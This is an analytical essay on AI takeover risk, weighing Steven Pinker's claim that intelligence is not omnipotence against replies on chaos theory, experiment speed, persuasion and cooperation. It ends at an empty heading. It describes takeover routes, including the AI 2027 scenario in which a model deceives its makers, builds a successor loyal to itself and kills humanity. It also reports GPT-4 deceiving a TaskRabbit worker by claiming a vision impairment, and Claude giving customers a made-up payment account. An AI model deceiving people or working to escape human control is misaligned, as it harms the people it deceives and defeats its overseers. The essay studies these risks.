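# Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence is not omnipotence

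## The argument in Enlightenment Now (2018)

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker defends reason, science and humanism, largely with data showing that people today live longer, richer and safer lives than their ancestors did. One chapter addresses the objection that a single catastrophe, such as nuclear war, an engineered plague or artificial intelligence, could undo this progress. Pinker concludes that no machine could take over the world through intelligence alone, because it would also have to learn about the world through observation and experiment, and would need materials, energy and people willing to help.

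Pinker argues against takeover scenarios, in which an AI system gains lasting control over humanity against its will or destroys humanity. The system is usually a superintelligence, one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In many versions it reaches that level through "foom", a very fast rise in ability in which the AI uses each improvement to make the next. The word imitates a comic-book sound effect. In his endnotes, Pinker traces the idea of foom to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, for the story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips.

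*We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from the chapter published in Popular Science, reproduces the argument nearly word for word. Pinker names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as two famous people who worry about AI, and replies that most AI experts are not worried. The book's endnote cites a 2014 poll in which 8 percent of the hundred most-cited AI researchers feared an existential catastrophe. It also lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, soon to be one of Pinker's main opponents, among the sceptics. As Pinker reconstructs the worriers' reasoning, humans are more intelligent than animals and have tamed or exterminated them, and technologically advanced societies have done the same to less advanced ones, so a super-smart AI would do it to us. He finds this about as sensible as fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

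Pinker makes two objections to the fear that intelligent machines will dominate us. The first is that it confuses intelligence with motivation. Being smart, he argues, is not the same as wanting something, and the human appetite for dominance comes from natural selection. The second is that it exaggerates what a machine could do if it did want to dominate. Pinker thinks the people who worry about this treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", which leads them to imagine a machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". The two objections are independent, since a machine could have either the desire to dominate or the ability to do so without the other.

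### Four claims about the limits of intelligence

Pinker's case against boundless intelligence rests on four claims. The first is that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", many separate mechanisms that each have their own knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. People have gadgets for finding food and charming mates, and computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting accounts. If that is right, there is no single quantity that an AI could increase without limit. Pinker's endnotes credit the technology writer Kevin Kelly with the same argument, and Kelly (2017), in *Wired*, listed five assumptions behind the takeover scenario that he thought lacked any evidence. Whether intelligence behaves like one quantity later became a separate dispute. But the claim is a weaker objection to takeover than it seems, because a machine with ten thousand gadgets, each better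 than its human counterpart, would be formidable even without a single "intelligence".

Pinker next contrasts a real knower with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and computes the whole future from them. A real knower has to "acquire information about the messy world of objects and people", one domain at a time.

Pinker therefore argues that knowledge is acquired by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster". As a result, understanding "does not obey Moore's Law", the long-running trend of chips holding more and more transistors. He adds that an AI cannot skip the testing by reading everything on the internet, because "Big data is still finite data".

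Pinker's last point is that an AI would need human cooperation. Without it, he writes, an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He borrows his main illustration from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. In it, a superintelligent AI instantly designs a faster chip for itself, but then has to manufacture it. Chip factories consume enormous amounts of energy, draw materials from all over the world, and need sealed rooms with airlocks, filters and specialised equipment. Someone has to acquire, transport, house, power and test all this.

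Naam's example is stronger evidence against foom than against takeover. A factory that takes three years to build delays the AI by three years, and better software for existing chips needs no new factory. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam draws the suitably modest conclusion that a "hard takeoff" (another name for foom) is unlikely.

Pinker's other illustration comes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the astronaut Dave Bowman uses a screwdriver to disable the ship's computer, HAL, after it turns on the crew. The example is odd because HAL has by then killed the other four astronauts on board, using equipment and life support that people had put under its control. The scene does support the point that software runs on hardware someone can switch off, but it also shows how much harm the software can do before that happens.

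Pinker developed the argument over several years. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), an essay for the website Edge, already separates ability from motive in almost the same words as the book, but it doesn't include Laplace's demon or the theory of knowledge. It argues that humanity is safe mostly because progress in AI is "hype-defyingly slow", which leaves time for correction "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". The 2018 argument is sturdier in one respect, because it rests on the nature of knowledge and so need not collapse, as an argument from slow progress would, if progress turns out to be fast.

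In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written for the 2019 anthology *Possible Minds*, Pinker sharpens two points. He adds that learning about the world goes at "the pace at which events unfold in the physical world", which turns his claim about method into a claim about speed, the form in which people debated it in 2022. He also argues that an AI would need more extensive human cooperation. It would have to build its own processors, the infrastructure that feeds them and the robotic parts that connect it to the world, and it could do so only if its "human victims" worked to give it control of "vast portions of the engineered world".

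In *Enlightenment Wars*, a January 2019 reply to critics, Pinker borrows an explanation from the roboticist Rodney Brooks for why intelligent people imagine an omnipotent machine. If Isaac Newton were given an iPhone and saw it play films and do sums, he might well guess that it could also run forever without charging or turn lead into gold, because he would not know the technology's limits. People who imagine a distant AI do not know its limits either. The analogy is a fair warning against assuming that an unknown machine can do anything, but it does not help predict what the machine will be unable to do.

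### How far ahead anyone can see

The claim about Laplace's demon is the easiest of the four to test, because physicists have a theory of how far ahead anyone can predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this theory to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They assume a superintelligence whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to every weaker system.

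Their tool is chaos theory. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Laplace's demon escapes the problem because its data are exact. A real forecaster has approximate data, and in a chaotic system approximate data give even approximately right forecasts only for a while. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the physics, give the standard estimate of how long:

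T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is the forecast horizon, or how long predictions stay usable. δ is the error in measuring the starting state, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because the error grows exponentially, it reaches δe^(λt) after a time t. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives T.

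The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Making the measurements a thousand times better then extends the horizon by ln(1000)/λ, or about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To see one extra year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements better by a factor of about 10^55. For comparison, the Earth is about 10^17 times as wide as an atom. Thinking speed does not appear in the formula, so a cleverer forecaster can do better only by building better instruments and a better model of the system.

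Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives a small-scale example. Each time a pinball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. An uncertainty that starts at the size of an atom is as large as the bumpers after twelve bounces. Better instruments can extend the prediction only so far, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale.

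Real weather is messier than the formula, and some recent evidence about it seems at first to help the demon. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study whose model had errors doubling every five days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would add 50 days to a forecast, not 20. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days. Their own experiment used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of cases, with a longer run of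 weather to fit, the forecasts kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions. Much of the adjustment had also evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since when Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, on day four. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) supports this, reporting that forecasts improved by a similar amount when the starting conditions were left alone and GraphCast itself was adjusted. So the two-week limit may well be less strict than textbooks say, and a superintelligence might forecast the weather a good deal better than people do, but the range of its forecasts would still grow only logarithmically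 with the precision of the starting conditions.

Takeover scenarios depend more on predicting people than on predicting weather, and people are only partly predictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of scenario that chaos undermines: an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow. Such a plan would require something close to Laplace's demon. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) rejects as clearly false the idea that people are unpredictable across the board, since some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Most employees, for example, will turn up for work on Monday. Heninger and Johnson conclude only that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control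 over a person. They add that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when one can't predict the particular course of events.

### The missing premise

Pinker is right, then, that no machine can be Laplace's demon. Getting from there to the safety of humanity takes another step, which is easiest to see with the argument laid out in full:

1. No real system can know everything or do anything it likes.
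2. Taking over the world requires something close to knowing everything or being able to do anything.
3. So no real system can take over the world.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and chaos theory alone is enough to establish the half of line 1 that concerns knowledge. The problem is line 2, which Pinker does not defend in 2018. He treats it as already conceded by his opponents because they tell stories about machines that have such powers.

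Pinker's objection is fair against some scenarios. An AI that turns all reachable matter into paper clips, or rewires every human brain for happiness, does seem to need what he calls "perfect control of every molecule in the universe", which nothing has. But the objection does not answer a more modest scenario, in which the machine is only a better planner, programmer and negotiator than the people trying to stop it. Pinker's own summary of the worriers' case includes the awkward precedent of societies that conquered others. These societies could not forecast the weather a month ahead and had wildly mistaken beliefs about medicine and much else, but they had the advantage they needed over particular opponents. Pinker's remark that human conquerors evolved to want dominance concerns their motives and does not address this point about ability.

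Readers of the AI Impacts essays made a related objection on the forum LessWrong. One, replying to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argued that a capable system would make plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another, commenting on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, argued that the more an agent can steer events, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. A pilot can land in a gusty wind without predicting the gusts, by correcting for each one as it comes. A separate post, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that these limits would prevent it from outsmarting humanity.

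An agent can steer instead of predicting only if it can keep observing and acting. With omniscience set aside, Pinker's argument therefore rests mostly on his claim that an AI would be a brain in a vat. The 2018 version of that claim says that an AI can do nothing without human cooperation, which hardly anyone disputes. To conclude that AI is safe, Pinker would have to add that people would withhold their cooperation, or that a takeover would need more of it than an AI could obtain. His 2019 phrase about "vast portions of the engineered world" suggests the latter, but he doesn't estimate how much cooperation would be enough. His first critics focused on that gap, citing persuasion, money and hired labour as ways an AI could obtain cooperation.

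## First replies, 2018 to 2020: whether a takeover needs omnipotence

The obvious reply to Pinker is that a takeover requires only a large enough advantage over particular opponents, not unlimited power. A company can drive its rivals out of business without being able to predict the economy. If this reply is right, Pinker's unstated premise that a takeover requires omnipotence is false, and the dispute is about how large an advantage an AI would need and how much human cooperation it could get.

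The reply is older than Pinker's book. Nick Bostrom, whom Pinker cites for the paper-clip story, gave the fullest version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six kinds of task at which an AI might greatly excel: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom calls great skill at any one of these a "superpower". The word can't have helped persuade sceptical readers, but the tasks are fairly mundane. People and organisations already do all of them, some much better than others.

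Three of the six are ways of getting cooperation. An AI that was good at manipulation could recruit supporters or talk its guards into letting it out. It could take computing power, money and control of machines by hacking, and with money it could buy hardware and hire people. So Bostrom can agree with Pinker that a brain in a vat is harmless, but he doubts that it would stay in the vat.

Bostrom also says the AI would need a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. This doesn't settle the argument with Pinker, because the definition counts any lead big enough to win as decisive. Whether a modest lead would be enough depends on how well the opponents can resist, which we can't learn from a list of the AI's abilities.

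### Torres and Häggström

Pinker's two most persistent early critics said little about this argument. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, came closest to addressing it, before Pinker's book was published. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) replied to the magazine publisher Michael Shermer, who had drawn on an earlier essay of Pinker's. Torres argued that intelligence brings power, because a smarter organism can change its environment more effectively, as when humans bulldoze ant colonies to build suburbs, even though they do not hate ants. Torres wrote that a superintelligence would not need a robot body, since its "fingers or tentacles" would be "any electronic device or process within reach", including laboratory equipment, satellites and the global economy.

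Torres's argument depends mostly on the words "within reach", but Torres doesn't explain how the AI would come to have all this within reach. The bulldozer is also a better example for Pinker than for Torres, because even the cleverest person needs mines, steelworks, factories and thousands of other people to make one. Torres also calculated that a simulated brain could earn a doctorate in under five minutes, compared with more than eight years for a person, but this could be true only of a doctorate that requires no laboratory work.

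After *Enlightenment Now* appeared, Torres mostly attacked its scholarship. The second part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* goes through Pinker's text almost sentence by sentence, disputing his use of quotations, his account of the Y2K computer bug and his claims about psychological bias. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, Torres (2019) reported that Stuart Russell had confirmed by email that Pinker was wrong to list him as a sceptic. On ability, Torres said only that serious researchers fear losing control of algorithms smarter than humans, not a robot uprising.

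Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He complained that Torres had offered "no defense against the arguments I made", only appeals to authority. That complaint is fair for the argument about omnipotence. Pinker's defense of how he had classified Russell is weaker. He quoted Russell's remark that "there are reasons for optimism", but as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out, that remark introduces a list of things people could do to avert the danger.

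Häggström had already met Pinker on a panel at the European Parliament in October 2017. In *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, Häggström (2017) answers four of Pinker's arguments, including that worrying the public about AI could make people give up on the future and that nobody would be foolish enough to program a machine with bad goals. None of the four is about the limits of intelligence. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) endorses Torres's criticisms but doesn't discuss those limits either.

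*Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (Häggström, 2021) answers people who treat an AI's silly mistakes as proof that it could never be dangerous. Häggström wrote that AI was already better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so one should ask which abilities an AI would need to seize power rather than whether it had surpassed humans at everything. He guessed that language mattered most, because people control so much of the world by talking and writing. He also described a program that was better than any human at Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a maze, apparently without grasping that a box pushed into a corner is stuck. A machine can evidently win without knowledge that every beginner has, though Sokoban has no opponent and an AI attempting a takeover would face people trying to stop it.

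### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, answered Pinker in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker complained that much of the discussion treats superintelligence as a kind of magic. Russell replied with an example of an ordinary advantage. In the first Gulf War, he said, American commanders made decisions so much faster than the Iraqis that the Iraqi army could not respond in time, and the allied forces defeated it step by step. A human general might be in the same position against an AI, and so might a chief executive whose competitor relied on one.

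Pinker replied that such examples assume a smarter system will compete with us. This repeats his argument about motives and doesn't answer Russell's point about ability. A better reply would have been that the allies also controlled the air and had better tanks and an enormous supply operation. Without fuel they would have lost, however quickly they made decisions, so the war doesn't show how far speed alone would have got them.

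The sharpest exchange was about testing. Pinker had said that engineers would naturally test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell doubted that testing could give much assurance. He pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that produced some wrong answers, and he argued that testing a superhuman AI would require simulating the whole world along with every use the system might make of it. Pinker replied that the complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure would also stop anyone from building the kind of superintelligence that takeover scenarios need. He argued that such a system could not allow for "the fantastically chaotic and unpredictable reactions of humans", and could learn about the physical world only by experiment, "at a rate determined by the physical world".

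The argument is clever, but only about half of it works. Building something is usually easier than proving that it will never fail. Intel, for example, built a very good chip but sold it with a fault it hadn't found. Planning a takeover is like building in that a single successful plan is enough. But an AI that has to hide its intentions is also somewhat like someone trying to prove that a chip will never fail, because a single mistake in front of a suspicious engineer might expose it. Human unpredictability is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that allows only one attempt, but much less of an obstacle to a plan made of many small steps, each of which looks harmless if it goes wrong.

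Russell conceded part of Pinker's case. He said that some of the powers that worry people are "nonphysical", and he called it complete nonsense that a system could predict a person's words a hundred years ahead to the millisecond. But he argued that a system could still have serious global consequences, and borrowed the computer scientist Danny Hillis's argument that corporations are already such systems. His example was the fossil fuel industry, which can be seen as an algorithm that maximises a badly chosen quantity, roughly its future profits, regardless of the damage to the climate. Although people warned of the danger a century ago, in Russell's view the industry has "outwitted the rest of the human race".

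Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He is probably right that this explains most of the history without any outwitting. A corporation is also a poor model of an AI acting alone, since its abilities are those of the thousands of people who work for it. But Pinker's explanation is a problem for his claim about cooperation. If he is right, the industry got help from nearly everyone on Earth by selling them something useful, and kept getting it for decades after the harm was known. An AI that people found as useful as petrol might also get their help without outwitting them.

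Russell did not think it very plausible that AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by strict limits on further development if nobody could find a way to make the systems safe. He was in effect predicting that people would withdraw their cooperation in time. Pinker's argument needed that premise but did not include it.

### Persuasion

Russell's own example of machine influence in the Future of Life Institute debate was social media. He said the programs that choose what billions of people see and read every day are very simple and do not know that human beings exist, yet they learn to manipulate people to meet the targets their owners set. These programs did not have to outwit anyone to reach that position, because companies installed them and users kept coming back. But learning what keeps someone scrolling does not enable a program to argue for anything.

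Chatbots can persuade people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

The chatbot argued openly and the facts supported its case, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could slowly brainwash a population without anyone noticing. The experiment is more relevant to an AI that openly argues it should have more responsibility because it does the work better, since that claim may well be true.

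Persuading people to give up a conspiracy theory is still a long way from controlling a society. People lose very little by giving up a conspiracy theory. A takeover would require them to hand over things they have strong reasons to guard, and to keep doing so while other people, perhaps with their own AI systems, argued against it. But an average over thousands of people is weak evidence about the handful who control a data centre or a weapons system, and an AI might need to persuade only the most gullible of them.

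### Money, hired labour and computer access

The evidence on money comes from *Project Vend* (2025), which describes how Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. It could also pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to do the physical work. It asked customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and at one point promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

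In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the business mostly stopped having weeks at a loss. But Claude was ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions until someone mentioned that American law forbids trading in onion futures, and it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

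Today's models are much stronger and would presumably run the shop better, but people might still have to supply as much as they did in the experiment. Anthropic and Andon Labs provided the premises, the starting money, the legal standing to trade and the workers who filled the fridge. An AI acting against its owners would have to get all of these from somebody else. Even a profitable snack business is a very small step towards the chip factory in Naam's example, since an advanced chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars.

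Hiring people for small jobs is easier. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that in a safety test the model had got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers helped with the practical steps, so the model was far from acting independently, but the worker cooperated with a machine without knowing it. Pinker's phrase "human cooperation" has to include cases like that. A workforce large enough to run an economy would be much harder to deceive, because its members would talk to one another, and to journalists, tax inspectors and the police.

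As for computer access, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. People chose the targets, though. A company also has staff who can notice an intruder and disconnect machines, and a society has many companies, along with courts, banks and armies that don't hand over their authority to whoever controls a server.

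### AI 2027, step by step

Each ability alone is weak evidence of a coming takeover, so people who fear a takeover usually describe several abilities working together. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who became Pinker's opponent in 2026, co-wrote it. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins by quoting the climax of the darker of the scenario's two endings, under the heading "Really? Really?". In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

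The earlier part of the scenario explains where the factories and drones come from. Quoted without it, the passage does sound like a story about an omnipotent machine.

| Step in the scenario | Willing humans | Factories or robots |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over most of the research at a leading AI company | Staff, investors and the government | Existing data centres and a supply of chips |
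| Evidence emerges that the newest system is deceiving its makers, and an oversight committee narrowly votes to keep using it | The committee | None |
| That system designs a successor loyal to itself | Staff who put the successor to work, unaware of its loyalties | Data centres |
| Officials and the public come to rely on the successor | Officials, voters and customers | None |
| Special economic zones fill with robots and the factories that make them | Governments that grant land and permission, and workers at the start | Both, in enormous numbers |
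| The American and Chinese systems agree on a shared replacement, Consensus-1 | Both governments, which believe they are securing peace | New hardware for the replacement |
| Consensus-1 exterminates humanity | None | Weapons, drones and an economy that runs without people |

In the scenario, humans cooperate willingly at every step except the last, though many are deceived about what they are helping. Intelligence alone never produces a factory, and the scenario is consistent with nearly everything Pinker says about an AI's dependence on people and materials. It differs from his view in its prediction that people will provide the labor and materials, because the AI is useful and each government is afraid of falling behind the other.

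The row about robots matters most, because after it the AI no longer needs anyone's consent. Russell had made a related point in the 2020 debate while arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. He said that there are a hundred million or more Kalashnikov rifles in private hands, but each one needs a person to carry it, and an army of a million needs perhaps another ten million people to feed, train, transport and protect it. This need for people is a large part of why those rifles have not killed a big share of humanity, and autonomous weapons remove it. So a takeover needs less human cooperation as machines learn to do more of the physical work. HAL needed a crew and a ground station, but a machine that controlled robot factories, power plants and repair shops would need much less human help.

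How soon that could happen depends on how quickly the machinery can be built, and this is the part of the scenario most open to objection. The present evidence on persuasion and computer access bears on the steps that need little or no new machinery. But we can learn almost nothing from the experiments with shops about whether an AI could run a mine, a power grid and a robot factory together without human workers. Pinker can reasonably say that anyone who expects a self-sufficient robot economy within a few years is assuming that the hard part can be done that quickly.

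He says less about the committee. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and a small group of people keeps control of the AI.

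## The 2022 debate: fast thinking and slow experiments

How soon a machine could do without human workers depends partly on how fast it could discover things nobody yet knows. Pinker had said in 2020 that a machine could learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow. In June 2022 he defended that claim against Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Aaronson published the exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

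Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is right, since Einstein published the theories ten years apart, in 1905 and 1915, and a thousandth of ten years is less than four days. The simulated Einstein could also propose experiments to human physicists, but a six-month experiment would feel to him like a 500-year wait.

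Aaronson then added simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, along with thousands of copies of them all. He thought such minds would soon dominate intellectual life and leave people little to do except understand and apply their results. He granted that they would still have limited power over the physical world.

Pinker replied that Einstein himself was not a genius in many areas, including quantum physics, and that a faster Einstein would only have recommended world government sooner. His more interesting objections were to speed itself. He argued that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster gains only "a rounding error". If each extra bit in a theory's length doubles the number of candidates, the faster searcher can examine theories only ten bits longer in the same time, because 2^10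 is about a thousand. Weather forecasters face a similar logarithmic limit.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein did not find relativity by trying theories at random, and the simulation has all of his talent for finding shortcuts. Aaronson is right. Pinker had written that progress depends on the quality of an intelligence and not only its speed, but the thought experiment starts with Einstein's intelligence and then speeds it up.

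The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a better objection in the comments. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, which would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein would have produced general relativity within a week, but he doubted that anyone could say how much more would have followed. Aaronson answered that the fast minds could form a whole community rather than being limited to one genius. He also thought it was radical to assume that Einstein would have added little if he had a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge.

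Pinker's other objection was that science does not advance by "deduction from a silicon armchair". Somebody still has to build the particle accelerators and space probes and run the clinical trials, and the data arrive "at a rate set by the world". He concluded that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. That is surely true, but it does not rule out making science a hundred times faster.

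### What waiting does to a speedup

Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for the world, for example for cells to grow or for patients to recover. The rest of the time, 1 − w, goes on thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project takes w + (1 − w)/s of its old duration. The overall speedup is therefore

speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

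| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The top row strongly supports Pinker, because when half the time is spent waiting, a mind a thousand times faster than ours finishes only slightly sooner than one ten times faster. The bottom row supports Aaronson. The result depends almost entirely on w, which Pinker did not estimate.

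A faster thinker probably wouldn't run the same experiments in the same order, though the formula also assumes it would. A laboratory with twenty candidate drugs, each needing a three-month test, takes five years to test them one at a time but three months to test them all at once, if it has enough benches and staff. Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, as with much of the airflow over a wing, but it can't reveal a law that nobody has put into it. A researcher with a subjective year to plan each morning's work could also design better experiments, so few of them should fail to distinguish between rival theories.

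These methods fail when researchers want to study the delay itself. To find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, doctors must follow them for five years, however many they enrol. Doctors can rely on an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, only after someone has followed other patients long enough to learn that it predicts survival. Running experiments in parallel also fails when each result determines what to try next.

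Einstein's theories show that some discoveries have to wait for new observations and others don't. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, so a good enough thinker might have found it 43 years early. Astronomers had also measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before general relativity accounted for it. But they had to wait for a total solar eclipse to check that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts.

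### How much a little data can tell

One way to reduce the waiting is to learn more from each observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made an extreme case for this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about a humanity much cleverer than ours. The stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after about four million bits, which form a picture, and resumes ten years later with another. From a few such pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually escape into it, after half a billion years of their own time, which is only three days for the slow-thinking aliens.

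Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its favourite theory, by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. He accepts that inference has a limit, since one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty fully informative bits can pick one theory out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

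In a 2023 reply, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, argued that most of those bits don't help with gravity. A machine could learn a great deal from the first few frames of the apple, such as that solid objects exist in three dimensions, but the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

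The film would also fit many other theories. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To illustrate this, titotal included pictures of an apple and some grass in the post, then revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained no theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, and a machine with enormous computing power might well manage that. But a theory on a long list of candidates is not much use for building anything until observation has ruled out the others. Even in the story, the humans get a good deal of outside help. They read the aliens' physics papers, which report the aliens' experiments, and at the end they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. Yudkowsky has also been careful about evidence for his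 claim. When a LessWrong post, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, described a program that found physical laws in data, he agreed in the discussion that the program did not support him and called it mostly a "rigged demo".

Real AI systems start with far more than three frames. They learn from a large part of what people have written, including the results of centuries of experiments. titotal accepts that an AI with the same information we had could reach present-day physics much faster than we did. So it is more useful to ask how many discoveries people could make from existing data but have missed. The argument that special relativity could have been discovered in 1862 suggests that there may be quite a few.

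### Many copies instead of one genius

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagined an AI with roughly the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

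In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a similar estimate for real hardware in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. At the speed of human thought, that would be the output of about 80 million people. Based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, it would be the output of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027.

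Karnofsky's argument avoids Pinker's doubts about superintelligence, since hundreds of millions of ordinary engineers would be formidable even if none were geniuses. But it is still open to the objection that thinking can't replace experiments, because seven million extra biologists would soon have to wait for space in the world's laboratories. Copies of one system are also likely to share its blind spots, so a million copies of Davis's mediocre scientist would probably all reject the existence of atoms.

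### Amodei's forecast for biology

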